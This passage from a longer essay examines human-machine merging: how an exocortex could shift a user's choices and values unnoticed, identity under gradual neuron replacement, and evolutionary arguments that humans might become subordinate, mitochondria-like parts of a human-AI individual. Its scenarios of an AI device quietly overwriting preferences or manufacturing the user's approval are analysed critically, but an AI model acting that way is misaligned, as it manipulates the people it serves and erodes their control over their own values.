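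They offer some evidence that the cortex could learn to use such an addition. When surgeons rerouted visual signals to the hearing cortex of young animals, that cortex developed visual representations. Adults who receive camera images as touches on the tongue eventually begin to experience them as sight. The adult cortex is much less adaptable than a young one, though, and an exocortex might keep gaining fresh areas that were ready to learn. Sotala and Valpola expect it to take over more of the work as the brain ages. (Whether the person would survive this is a separate question.)

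As far as they can tell, having an exocortex do part of one's thinking would not feel like anything in particular. People don't notice where in the brain their thinking happens, or when a memory gradually moves from one region to another. This is speculation about a device that nobody has built, but if it is right, the woman couldn't tell by introspection how much of her thinking the machine was doing.

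### When the joint choice changes

A toy calculation shows what this could do to a decision. Say the woman has to choose between keeping her father in his own house, option A, and moving him into a care home, option B. Her brain favours A by 0.6 to 0.4, and her exocortex favours B by 0.7 to 0.3. If the exocortex carries a share w of the weight, then

support for A = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 0.6 − 0.3w

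Option A wins as long as this value is above 0.5, so the choice switches to B once the exocortex has more than a third of the weight.

| Weight of the exocortex | Support for A | Support for B | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | A |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | B |

The choice changes while her brain still has most of the weight. As the exocortex's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.34, support for A falls only from 0.501 to 0.498. If her brain had favoured A by 0.9 to 0.1, the exocortex would have needed more than two thirds of the weight to change the choice. As its weight grew, the exocortex would therefore change her choices first on questions where she was nearly undecided and last on those where her convictions were firmest.

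The formula is the same weighted sum that shared control uses for a cursor. A man who wants his cursor to go left still wants that when it goes right, and he can see that something is wrong. In biased competition, however, the losing option fades on both sides, so if the machine's preference won, the woman would stop wanting to keep her father at home and would think that she had changed her mind.

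Her brain would also learn from these joint decisions. Suppose the exocortex carries only a fifth of the weight and never changes its view, while her brain's preference moves a tenth of the way towards the joint figure after each similar decision. The joint choice changes to B after 10 decisions. After 21, her brain would choose B by itself, so unplugging the machine then would not restore her old preference.

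If the exocortex learns from the joint figure as fast as her brain does, each side moves towards the other. Support for A stays at 0.54 however many decisions they make, so A keeps winning. The outcome therefore depends on which side learns as well as how much weight each side has. A company that fixed its exocortexes' preferences at the factory could change its customers' values even if the machines never had most of the weight.

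The calculation leaves out a lot. Brain regions don't compete by simple averaging, and the exocortex might have a lot of weight on some subjects and hardly any on others. It could also introduce an option C that she had never considered. A more serious limitation is that biased competition is a theory of attention, not of values. If Steven Byrnes is right that human motivation ultimately comes from a small steering subsystem below the cortex, an exocortex joined only to the cortex would leave that source intact. It could still change which considerations she had in mind when she chose, and over many years that might make nearly as much difference.

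The numbers also can't show whether B is a mistake. The exocortex may favour the care home because it has detected that her father has twice left the gas on.

### Warwick's cyborg values

The British engineer Kevin Warwick expects people who merge with machines to acquire values of their own. He has experimented on himself. In 1998 a doctor implanted a radio chip in his arm to open doors and switch on lights, and surgeons later connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm. He used the array to sense his surroundings by ultrasound, control a robotic hand over the internet and exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system.

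Warwick (2003), in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics*, warned that cyborgs might act against the interests of humanity. In *Transhumanism*, Warwick (2016) says he thinks someone who wears a computer in her glasses is still an autonomous human being. But if a computer network is connected to her nervous system, he thinks her thoughts start from a different basis and her moral decisions are "no longer of purely human form". He wonders whether such people would regard ordinary humans much as humans now regard cows, and adds that he is happy with the situation as long as he is one of the cyborgs.

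The argument has a gap, because a decision can change in form without changing in content. A person with a cochlear implant hears partly by machine, but nobody expects her moral views to be unusual as a result. Warwick's own experiments gave him new abilities, but he doesn't report that they gave him new values. He also accepts that existing technology may have altered morals to some extent but has mostly left them as they were.

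*Cyborgs r us* (2004) argues that people could carry or wear most of the tools they might build into their bodies, so cyborgs are both less threatening to human nature and less promising than they seem. This is convincing for stronger limbs and internet links, but less so for an exocortex, which would influence what a person thought before she had a finished thought to compare with its suggestion. The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* found that some writers regard these devices as one more step in a long history of tools, while others fear a loss of humanity.

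Sotala and Yampolskiy replied to de Garis that much depends on how brain-like the addition is. Their reply also applies to Warwick, though they allow that even modest differences could conceivably produce cyborg values. Their view improves on Warwick's because engineers can check how brain-like an addition is.

A design that resembles the brain doesn't guarantee familiar values, since people have similar brains and still differ in their values. Sotala and Valpola give an example in which two people who both want to promote communism join their minds, study it further, and find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They add that even minds with the same core preferences might develop entirely new ones after merging that neither could have predicted.

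Resembling the brain also makes the addition more powerful. An exocortex can tip the balance in the cortex only if it follows the cortex's rules, which a pocket calculator doesn't. So a brain-like design might make bizarre values less likely while making it easier for the machine to pass on whatever values it has. An exocortex that started almost blank and learned from the woman's life alongside her would therefore probably be much safer than one a company had already trained.

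Some evidence suggests that human values are hard to overwrite from outside. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that cult brainwashing generally fails and that most members eventually leave. They conclude that people adopt only values they are already disposed to adopt. This is more encouraging about persuasion than about a device that might change the dispositions themselves.

### Growth or takeover

People's values also change without machines. A young man who grew up disliking foreigners might share a flat with one and, ten years later, be ashamed of his old views. Nobody would call that a takeover, so a change in the woman's values does not by itself show that the machine part has taken charge. The natural test is whether she endorses the change on reflection, but her answer can depend on when she gives it.

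She could judge the change before it affects her values, so that a machine can't create her approval by changing her first. But the young man at twenty would have been disgusted by the person he became, so this test would have ruled out a change for the better. People who allowed only the changes they already wanted would be stuck with the opinions they had when they made the rule.

Endorsement beforehand can also let bad changes through, because people agree to things they can't imagine. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss patients who agree, before getting an implant, to have it removed when the study ends. Such a patient hasn't yet lived with the device or depended on it, so she can't fully know what she is agreeing to lose. Zhao and Lin think her consent is valid when she gives it but shouldn't be final, and doctors should ask her again at intervals. They also want patients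 to be able to leave a study without agreeing to lose the device. The philosopher Thomas Blake, in *Technological Transcendence*, asks more broadly whether anyone can rationally choose to become a different sort of being. The Dutch patient is a partial exception, since he had already tried both states.

Asking again works well for someone like Leggett, whose device only warned her. But a device that acts on the brain has already changed the person by the time they answer again. An implant might, for example, make its users care less about privacy, so that they happily share their brain recordings with its maker. If the company surveyed them after a year, nearly all might say they were glad. Their approval would be sincere, but it would not be evidence that the change was good, because the implant would have produced that approval whether the change was good or bad.

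A person's later disapproval of a change can also mislead. Suppose another implant makes a selfish man notice when people around him are unhappy. He now lies awake worrying about his neighbours and wishes he had never had the operation. Yet he may have become a better man by the standards he always claimed to hold.

Small changes that the woman approves one at a time can add up to a change she would have refused. This can happen even though she considers each one while she is still nearly the person she was before it, which makes approval at every step seem safer. Suppose that at age thirty, when her father's wishes conflict with his safety, she gives his wishes a weight of 80 out of 100 and his safety 20. She would reject any aid that reversed those figures, but she considers a shift of two points trivial. If each aid shifts two points from his wishes to his safety, and she judges it against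 her view at the time, then after thirty approved aids his wishes have a weight of 20 and his safety 80, the reversal she would have rejected at the start.

She could catch this by comparing her values with a record she made at thirty, instead of with last year's. But the woman of thirty may have been wrong about what old people need, which is the same problem that endorsement beforehand has. Requiring approval of every step can also block good changes. Someone may come out of a year of mourning with better priorities, though she would not have chosen any week of it.

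All of these tests check whether she approves, not why her values changed. The young man changed his opinion because he got to know his foreign flatmate and found that it was false. He might well have kept it if the flatmate had been as he expected. So his new opinion depended on the facts, just as an assistant's conduct has to depend on its owner's values if she is to be in charge of it.

The same question applies to the exocortex that favoured a care home. If it changed her mind because her father kept leaving the gas on, and would have pushed her the other way had he been safe at home, she has learned something. If its training made it favour care homes whether or not he was safe at home, her values are being replaced, even if she is pleased with her decision. The toy calculation gives 0.7 for B in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

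She would have trouble telling them apart herself. She could ask for the machine's reasons, but it might be able to give good reasons for either option, and the woman in the 1999 report had reasons too. She could switch the machine off and see whether she still agreed. That worked for the Dutch patient, whose mind cleared without the stimulation, but it would work much less well after her brain had learned the machine's preference. Switching off an exocortex would also take away much of what she knew, perhaps including the fact about the gas, so she might be a worse judge of the question without it.

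Comparing many users might reveal more. Suppose ten thousand people with very different values receive the same kind of exocortex, and ten years later they agree with one another much more than they did. If they now agree that old people fall on stairs more often than they had supposed, they have probably just learned the facts. Learning is a much less likely explanation if they have all become keen to renew their subscriptions. The comparison would not detect a machine that changed each user in a different direction, and it would need records that the manufacturer might not want to share.

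## Whether the person survives gradual replacement

Comparing thousands of users might show whether an exocortex had changed what the woman cares about, but not whether she still existed. A person could become non-biological if an exocortex took over from their ageing brain, but philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which a surgeon replaces the brain piece by piece with parts that do exactly the same job.

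### Moravec's operation

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, imagines a patient who stays awake while a robot surgeon rests an instrument-filled hand on her brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models the tissue there. While the patient presses a button, the rest of her brain receives the program's signals instead of the tissue's. She presses and releases the button to compare the two, and should notice no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. She keeps her train of thought throughout, and when her skull is empty, the surgeon connects the program to a new body.

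In Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons instead. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so at one clump a second the operation would take about 27 years, almost as long as the woman took to collect her thirty aids.

The patient can't use the button to check that she is surviving. If the program sends the same signals as the tissue did, the rest of her brain will do what it would have done anyway, so she will say that she feels fine even if she is losing consciousness.

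### Chalmers's argument about fading experience

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that she would not be losing it. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He assumes that each silicon chip responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron it replaces did. The brain therefore keeps its functional organisation, the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. His argument goes roughly like this:

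1. Suppose that a complete silicon copy of a person's brain would have no experiences.
2. A surgeon could get from the person to the copy by replacing one neuron at a time, and the patient would behave in the same way at every stage.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade out.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature works like that.
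5. If it faded, the patient would at some stage be conscious, rational and completely wrong about his own experience.
6. Neither is plausible, so the copy would probably be conscious after all.

Chalmers calls the patient at the halfway stage Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says the players' shirts are bright red and yellow, though he sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a mild twinge. Some blind patients insist they can see, but Chalmers answers that, unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

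The philosopher John Searle suggested a more frightening possibility, that the patient knows she is going blind and tries to say so, but hears her own voice reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that a new thought such as "I can't see" would need something in the brain to carry it, but every part of this brain is doing what it would have done without the replacement.

Chalmers accepts that this argument isn't a proof, but he thinks it makes one view more plausible than another. The argument covers only parts that do the same job as the neurons they replace. Most people who want to merge with machines hope to think better than before, and the argument doesn't cover such an upgrade because it changes the functional organisation.

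A more basic limit is that the argument is about whether the copy is conscious, not whether it is the patient. By the same reasoning, a copy built next door while she was still alive would also be conscious, but it would not be her. The argument is also hard to adapt to survival, because it relies on the idea that a rational person could hardly be so wrong about what she is experiencing now. A copy built last night could easily be wrong about its past, since it would remember a childhood it never had.

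### A bronze statue that turns to gold

Mogensen (2025) makes the strongest objection in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, where he denies that experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade. He imagines admirers replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. By the end there is no bronze statue. Partway through, there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze statue, because nobody has settled how much gold a bronze statue can contain. But it is never a bronze statue of anyone other than Aristotle.

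Suppose that consciousness is a pattern of activity in a biological brain, and that the same pattern in silicon isn't consciousness. Halfway through the operation, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe still has a biological brain, and therefore no definite answer to whether he has experiences. If he does, they are the same as before and just as vivid, because the pattern hasn't changed. He never sees tepid pink, and he is never definitely both conscious and wrong about his experience.

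This requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that people evolved from single cells by small steps, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be very implausible.

Mogensen also has to assume that experience is a unified whole. Otherwise, a surgeon could replace only the neurons that handle vision, and Joe would go blind without noticing while still hearing the crowd. Mogensen replies that each part of an experience may be conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Both assumptions are controversial, but neither is strange, and together they block the argument.

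Mogensen also reports a simpler objection from the philosopher Ned Block. Joe's ability to observe his own experience is malfunctioning, so in a natural sense something is wrong with him. Calling him healthy because his brain functions as before assumes what Chalmers set out to show.

If these objections are right, the patient could end up as something like Bostrom's unconscious modules without ever having been able to complain, though the objections don't show that silicon can't be conscious. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) proposes testing chips by putting them in the parts of the brain that support consciousness and seeing whether the patient notices a deficit. That might expose a chip that worked differently from the neurons, but with a perfect duplicate, the patient would report no deficit whether or not she had one.

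### Thirty safe steps

Even if the chips are conscious, the patient may not survive, though she might reason that replacing one neuron can't end her life, so replacing all of them one by one can't either. The woman could make the same argument about her thirty aids.

The reasoning is faulty because small differences add up, just as thirty shifts of two points reversed the woman's priorities about her father. It can be very nearly true at every step that she is who she was before that step, yet false at the end that she is who she was at the start.

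Suppose each aid leaves 97 per cent of her memories, habits and concerns as they were and replaces the rest at random. After thirty aids, the share left from the start is 0.97 to the power of 30, or about 40 per cent. It falls below half at the twenty-third aid, which changed no larger a proportion of her than any other. (This doesn't show that she has gone, since people may change as much over thirty years without machines.)

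In *Future Minds*, Schneider (2008) retells a related example that Thomas Reid gave in 1785. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer who remembers the flogging, and then a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If two people are the same exactly when one remembers the other's life, then the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general, which is a contradiction. The usual repair is to require only an unbroken chain of overlapping memories, so that the general counts as the same person as the boy.

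But a chain of small changes can end almost anywhere. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a range of operations on himself. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells and change a few of his memories and character traits. Each further operation replaces slightly more of him with cells, memories and traits like those of the film star Greta Garbo. The most extreme leaves nothing of Parfit and produces a replica of Garbo at thirty.

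Parfit would plainly survive the mildest operation and not the most extreme. It is hard to believe that there is a sharp boundary between them, where a few more cells make the difference between life and death. He concluded that for operations in the middle of the range, the question of whether he would survive has no definite answer. Once someone knows which cells and memories remain, there is nothing more to find out. He compared it to asking whether a club that closed and reopened years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club.

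If Parfit is right, the lack of a fatal step is not evidence for or against the woman's survival.

Many people can't accept that there may be no answer to whether they would survive. If a doctor tells a man that whoever wakes up will be in agony, the man wants to know whether he will feel it, and it seems impossible to him that the question has no answer. Parfit thought this reaction came from a tacit belief in something like a soul, which must be either present or absent. He admitted that he didn't expect to lose the reaction fully himself.

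Parfit also argued that survival in the strict sense isn't what matters. Suppose surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, because they are two people, and he has no better claim to be one than the other. So strictly speaking he no longer exists. But this is hardly as bad as ordinary death, since he would have survived if just one of the transplants had succeeded. Parfit thought what matters is that someone in the future has enough of his memories, intentions and character, connected in the right way to his own. Since this comes in degrees, the woman could ask how much of it she still has, even if nobody can say whether she is strictly the same person.

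### Schneider's warning

Schneider thinks people who want to merge should be much more worried than this. In her 2008 paper, she argues that everyone has some essential properties, without which they would stop existing. To knowingly trade one away for a sharper mind would be "tantamount to suicide", because somebody else would get the sharper mind. Philosophers disagree about which properties are essential, and the main theories imply different risks:

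| What a person essentially is | Risk of replacing neurons with exact duplicates | Risk of greatly changing memory and character |
|---|---|---|
| A soul | None if the soul stays | None if the soul stays |
| A pattern of memory and character | None | Possibly fatal |
| A living brain | Fatal at some point | None if the brain stays |
| Nothing, because there is no self | Nobody to lose | Nobody to lose |

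She returned to the argument in 2019, in her book *Artificial You* and an article in the *Financial Times*. In an extract from the book, published by Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. According to TNW's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019), she didn't expect a few chips to do serious harm. She worried about replacing healthy brain tissue, and said any limit, whether 15 per cent or 75, seemed arbitrary.

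Someone who expects to survive an operation and doesn't has had a fatal accident, so "suicide" is the wrong word for most of these cases. But the warning is sound, because a healthy woman of forty has a strong reason to refuse an operation if respectable theories imply that it would kill her. Someone with a month to live has much less to lose. In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider said she might try some brain chips if she were dying of a tumour.

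Suppose a doctor replaces 1 per cent of a patient's neurons with silicon at each visit. Nobody can name the visit at which the patient turns into a replica, and in 2008 Schneider inferred from this that something is deeply wrong with the pattern theory. That doesn't follow, because some men are bald even though no exact number of lost hairs makes a man bald. The brain theory doesn't set an exact percentage of replaced neurons either, so the problem is no reason to prefer it.

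According to Schneider, advocates of merging generally favour the pattern theory because it would let them leave the brain behind. But the table shows that a large enhancement is most dangerous on that theory. The woman at sixty still has her whole brain, so on the brain theory she has survived, even though machines do nearly all her thinking. On the pattern theory, her survival depends on how much the machines have changed her.

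### The jewel

In the *Financial Times*, Schneider illustrated her argument with Greg Egan's science-fiction short story *Learning to Be Me* (1995). In the story, almost everyone has a small computer, called the jewel, in their skull. It receives the same sensory signals as the brain, and a device called the teacher corrects it whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, when the brain starts to decline. Surgeons give the jewel control of the body and turn off the teacher. They check for a week that the brain and jewel still match, and then throw the brain away.

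The narrator's parents switch without telling him, and he doesn't notice for three years. Later he mocks his frightened wife by asking at what "magic percentage" of replacement she would stop being herself. But he is frightened too, and runs away from his own operation.

The jewel learns slowly, but it replaces the brain all at once. The skull contains two complete systems for decades, and then surgeons destroy the brain. In her article, Schneider argues that the jewel could never have been you, because your brain and its consciousness existed alongside it. She thinks it implausible that your consciousness would move to the jewel when the brain was destroyed.

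This seems right about the jewel, but it is less convincing against Moravec's operation, in which the brain and the program share one train of thought and no complete second system exists until the end. *Artificial You* considers adding to the pattern theory a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Replacing neurons inside the skull would meet this requirement, but scanning someone and building an android elsewhere would not.

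Two months before the narrator has the operation, his teacher breaks down. The narrator finds that his body no longer does what he wants, and realises that he is the jewel and has never controlled anything. After the operation, he controls the body. He soon leaves Cathy, whom the man with the brain had said he loved. Because the teacher broke, the man's successor has feelings of its own instead of the man's feelings for her.

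In Egan's *Closer* (1992), the narrator switches from his brain to the jewel at eighteen without a qualm, because he has always thought of himself as the jewel. He sees the brain as only a "bootstrap device", much as Altman described humanity as a bootloader for digital intelligence. The law in the story identifies people by their jewel's serial number. If everyone thought this way, switching would stop being controversial, but that would not show that anyone survived it.

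### Why some people think the pattern is enough

Moravec thinks worries like Schneider's confuse a person with the "jelly" that person is made of. He compares himself to a sentence that passes from his head through a keyboard into thousands of books and remains the same sentence. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks, which can last for years although the water changes constantly. He adds that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month. That is an exaggeration, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime. A defender of the brain theory can also reply that a neuron with new molecules is still a living neuron.

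Schneider (2019) objects in *Should You Merge With A.I.?* that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists in time and causes things to happen. But a running program does both, and Moravec identifies himself with a process as well as a pattern.

Duplicates are a harder problem. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider discusses, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He gets up from the scanner in his old body, still with the tumour, while the android starts the life he wanted for himself. Both have his pattern, but they are plainly two people.

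Moravec would say that they begin as one person in two bodies and become two people as their lives diverge. On his view, killing one immediately would destroy nobody, but killing one after a year would be murder. On a more moderate version, the pattern is enough for survival if only one thing has it, but then Jake's survival could depend on whether a technician somewhere had made a second copy. Parfit would tell Jake to stop asking which one he is. Gradual replacement is the pattern theory's best case because it leaves only one candidate for being Jake.

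But even on the pattern theory, Moravec's patient may not survive the changes she makes to her mind after the operation. He expects her to speed it up a thousandfold, and then to alter it so that she isn't bored. She would also exchange memories and skills with other people, until most of what she remembered had happened to somebody else. Moravec himself says the concept of "you" would become fuzzy.

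### Identity and AI-assisted implants

Nobody can perform Moravec's operation, but philosophers have begun to ask similar questions about BCIs that use AI. In *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, Facal argues that such a device could preserve a person's memories while weakening other connections to her past. Suppose the woman has forgotten a holiday with her father, but her implant supplies the memory whenever she tries to recall it. Facal would count this as memory because it does the job of memory. Now suppose the implant also produces in her an intention to sell her father's house, and she acts on it without thinking it over. She still has her memories, but the intention didn't come from her earlier beliefs and plans.

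Facal concludes that survival requires a lasting structure of beliefs, reasons and intentions that a single agent endorses. This ties survival much more closely to being in charge, perhaps too closely. Someone who takes all her opinions from a domineering husband has lost much of her control over her life, but she is still alive. An implant could also produce the endorsement itself, like the one that made its users care less about privacy. Facal's condition seems better suited to deciding whether an action is really a person's own than whether that person has survived.

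### Losing the person or losing her values

Here are two ways the woman's story could end. In the first, she keeps her brain and survives by any ordinary standard, but her machines have slowly changed what she cares about. At thirty she would have kept her father at home, but at sixty she wants him in a care home for reasons unrelated to his safety. In the second, an operation ended her life at fifty. A silicon successor with her memories and her old values visits her father every Sunday and keeps him at home for as long as he is safe there.

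If she merged to live longer, the second ending is a complete failure, even if nobody notices. Her father is probably better off with the successor, though he might be horrified to learn what had happened. The people she affects have more reason to care about her values than about her survival.

In the first ending, she may still count as in charge, but only because the working definition ignores where her values came from. In the second ending, her old values still direct everything, but she can't change her mind or correct anything. A founder who dies and leaves his firm to a daughter who shares his aims is no longer in charge of it, even if the daughter runs it just as he would have wished.

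If the question is only whether human values keep steering the machines, a change in values is a more serious loss than the person not surviving. The successor starts with the woman's values, but how long it would keep them is less certain. In Egan's story, surgeons turn off the teacher when the jewel takes over and destroy the brain a week later. After that, nobody can compare the jewel with the original. If the successor's values changed, it might be the only one left to judge whether the change was for the better.

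A change of values would also be easier to detect than a death of this kind. A friend could compare the woman's behaviour at sixty with a record of her values at thirty. But a successor with all her memories would pass any test she would pass, and would sincerely tell the friend that the operation had gone well.

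## What a species that merged with its machines would value

If everyone merged with machines over several centuries, any friend who checked the woman's values against an old record would be changing too. Many of the changes would also come between generations, as children grew up with different values from their parents', so nobody would have to change their mind. Biologists have a theory of how separate living things become parts of a larger one, and a few have applied it to people and AI.

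### How separate things become one

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described what they called the major transitions in evolution. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that in many of these transitions, things that could once reproduce independently became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals, and solitary insects into colonies. Natural selection then acts on the larger unit, so beehives, for example, compete with other beehives.

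For this to last, something usually has to align the interests of the parts. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists several mechanisms, including bottlenecks. Most animals go through a bottleneck when they start life as a single fertilised egg. The cells of their bodies therefore share nearly all their genes and gain little by competing with one another, although some still do in cancer.

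The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes an experiment in which selection on wholes overrode selection on parts (Rainey, 2023, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*). Researchers put two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, into 60 small wells. An equal mixture looks yellow. Every two days they picked 30 wells and used cells from each to start two new wells. When they picked at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds, because green cells grow faster. When they picked the yellowest wells, the mixture stayed yellow. Being yellow didn't benefit either strain, and the color lasted only because the researchers chose which wells had descendants.

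### What happened to the mitochondria

The best-known natural merger produced the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another microbe, an archaeon. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Mitochondria can't survive outside the cell, and almost all complex cells need them to live.

Over time the bacterium lost 1,000 to 3,000 genes or passed them to the host's nucleus, according to *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*. Vertebrate mitochondria keep just 37 genes and need about 1,500 others that are in the nucleus (*Mito-nuclear co-evolution*).

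Most of those 1,500 probably didn't come from the bacterium. *Keeping mtDNA in Shape between Generations* reports that in mice and humans, only about 35 per cent of the proteins that cells send to their mitochondria closely match those of a related bacterium. Most of the others come from other genes in the nucleus, many of which took over jobs the bacterium used to do. Gabaldón and Huynen (2007), in *From Endosymbiont to Host-Controlled Organelle*, found that these jobs included copying the mitochondrion's genes, dividing it and regulating it. More than half of what remains of the original bacterium is involved in energy and making proteins. So the mitochondrion still does its work, but the host now controls its reproduction, which is why Gabaldón and Huynen say that the host "hijacked" it.

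In the merger that produced complex cells, the archaeal side contributed fewer genes but took control. Brueckner and Martin (2020), in *Bacterial Genes Outnumber Archaeal Genes in Eukaryotic Genomes*, examined 150 species with complex cells. Of the genes they could trace to one kind of ancestor or the other, 56 per cent were bacterial and 44 per cent archaeal. But the archaeal genes mostly handle genetic information, while the bacterial ones mostly run the cell's chemistry. In yeast, only about 7 per cent of genes have a known archaeal origin and about 30 per cent a bacterial one, yet the archaeal genes are more essential to survival (*Breaking through a phylogenetic impasse*). This is another reason to doubt de Garis's argument that a tiny human share of the computing would make the human part insignificant.

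It is harder to say whether people would be the host or the mitochondria. People came before AI, which makes them look like the host, and the host ended up in control. But AI increasingly stores and processes information, as the nucleus does in a cell. It is also unclear whether the side that starts a merger ends up in control, because nobody knows how the merger between the host and mitochondria started. According to *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, the ancestor of mitochondria may have been a parasite, a partner or something the host farmed for food.

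*Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models pairs of species that can't live apart, a host and a symbiont that lives inside it. In the model, selection usually favours symbionts that exploit the host, especially if they can move between unrelated hosts or if they mutate or reproduce faster than the host does. The two species' interests are more likely to align when symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, because a symbiont then leaves no descendants unless its host reproduces. Even then, the symbiont evolves to exploit the host if there are too few hosts.

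Personal AI looks more like the bad case. A company can send the same update to millions of unrelated people overnight, and its AI may go through dozens of versions in one human generation. This is only an analogy, since the biological model is about cells.

The comparison with mitochondria also has a more basic flaw, because bacteria have no values. Their history can show which side came to control reproduction, but not whose values prevailed. That merger took a vast number of generations, and neither microbe could foresee it. People can foresee merging with machines and pass laws about it.

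### Rainey and Hochberg's argument

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in the journal *PNAS* that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. They imagine an AI spread throughout society that doesn't reproduce, but learns from people, rewrites its own code and increasingly shapes what people do. People would reproduce and supply energy, and the AI would be the centre for information. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of their paper.

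According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), early signs of this include AI's influence on people's careers, education and choice of partner. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions may also find it hard to manage without it. But dependence alone doesn't make a new individual. People also depend on language, which Rainey himself says changed human evolution without producing one.

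Selection can act on people and AI together only if the combinations differ from one another, some leave more descendants than others, and the descendants resemble them. In his 2023 paper, Rainey suggested a simple way to bring this about. A law could require everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs to their children's. A child would then inherit her parents' AI along with their genes, without anyone altering her DNA. If some pairings of person and AI raised more children than others, those pairings would become more common. Rainey expects that people and AI would come to depend on each other until the law was no longer needed.

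This could fail if a fourteen-year-old deleted her parents' assistant and downloaded a better one. Unless Rainey's law stopped her, what she passed on to her own children would have little to do with what she inherited.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out three routes to a merger. AI could persist without reproducing, AI systems could reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, or children could inherit AI from their parents. Rainey concludes that non-reproducing AI would change how selection acts on people but would mostly fall short of creating a new individual. The main example he and Hochberg gave a year earlier was AI of this kind, so by his later standard it would not quite create a new individual.

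He also describes a version that doesn't depend on children. A company could store its routines, training and decision rules in an AI, then copy the AI into new companies that recruit their own people. The companies that copied themselves most reliably would spread, and they would tend to hire and keep people who did what the AI told them. Schönfeldt develops a similar idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. The company version seems the most realistic of these scenarios, because a company can copy itself in a year and already has a reason to.

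Rainey thinks that if humans and machines did merge, people could end up like mitochondria, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role". Having made AI would not protect them, since selection would act on the combination regardless of where its parts came from. Hochberg is less worried, and says that in many past transitions the parts lost some autonomy but more complex and stable forms of organisation emerged. That is true, but the added stability may not console people who have lost autonomy.

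Neither of them treats the outcome as fixed. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that they want people to steer the process and keep their agency. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's later paper only sets out how a merger could be recognised, and doesn't predict one.

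*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds to the *PNAS* article rather than disputing it. Shi argues that a group can be a unit of selection without being a single mind, and that people's dependence on AI doesn't settle whether a new centre of control has appeared. A driver may be helpless without her satnav, for example, but it is still an outside aid. Shi thinks a person and an AI would form one mind only if they shared memories of events that both could use and revise over time, in a way that was responsive to the person's goals. Nobody has shown that any existing system does this. Solé and colleagues, who include Hochberg, likewise describe even very close pairs of people and AI as "still distinctive agencies".

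If Shi is right, the merged species might have no values of its own. Its people would still have values, but these might have little effect on what the species did as a whole.

### Civilisations older than ours

Some writers think other species have probably been through this already. The historian Steven Dick argues that intelligence elsewhere in the universe is likely to be postbiological, meaning it has moved from flesh and blood to AI. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, he bases this on the likely age of other technological civilisations and on the power of cultural change.

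People have had radio for little more than a century, so any civilisation we detect is likely to be much older than ours. Dick adds in *The Postbiological Universe* (2006) that culture changes far faster than stars or species do. Yet people who search for alien signals typically assume that the senders are much older than us and still biological. If our technology could replace biological intelligence within a few centuries, a civilisation with a million years' head start has had time to do the same.

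*Evolution from biological to mechanical* (2019) lists several assumptions that the argument depends on. Intelligence must evolve elsewhere, be older than ours and lead to culture, and that culture must keep changing. The most doubtful assumption is that greater intelligence is a central goal of cultural change. A civilisation might decide it was intelligent enough, or limit its machines, as OpenAI now proposes. Dick himself admits the argument is ["not made with deductive rigour"](Dick).

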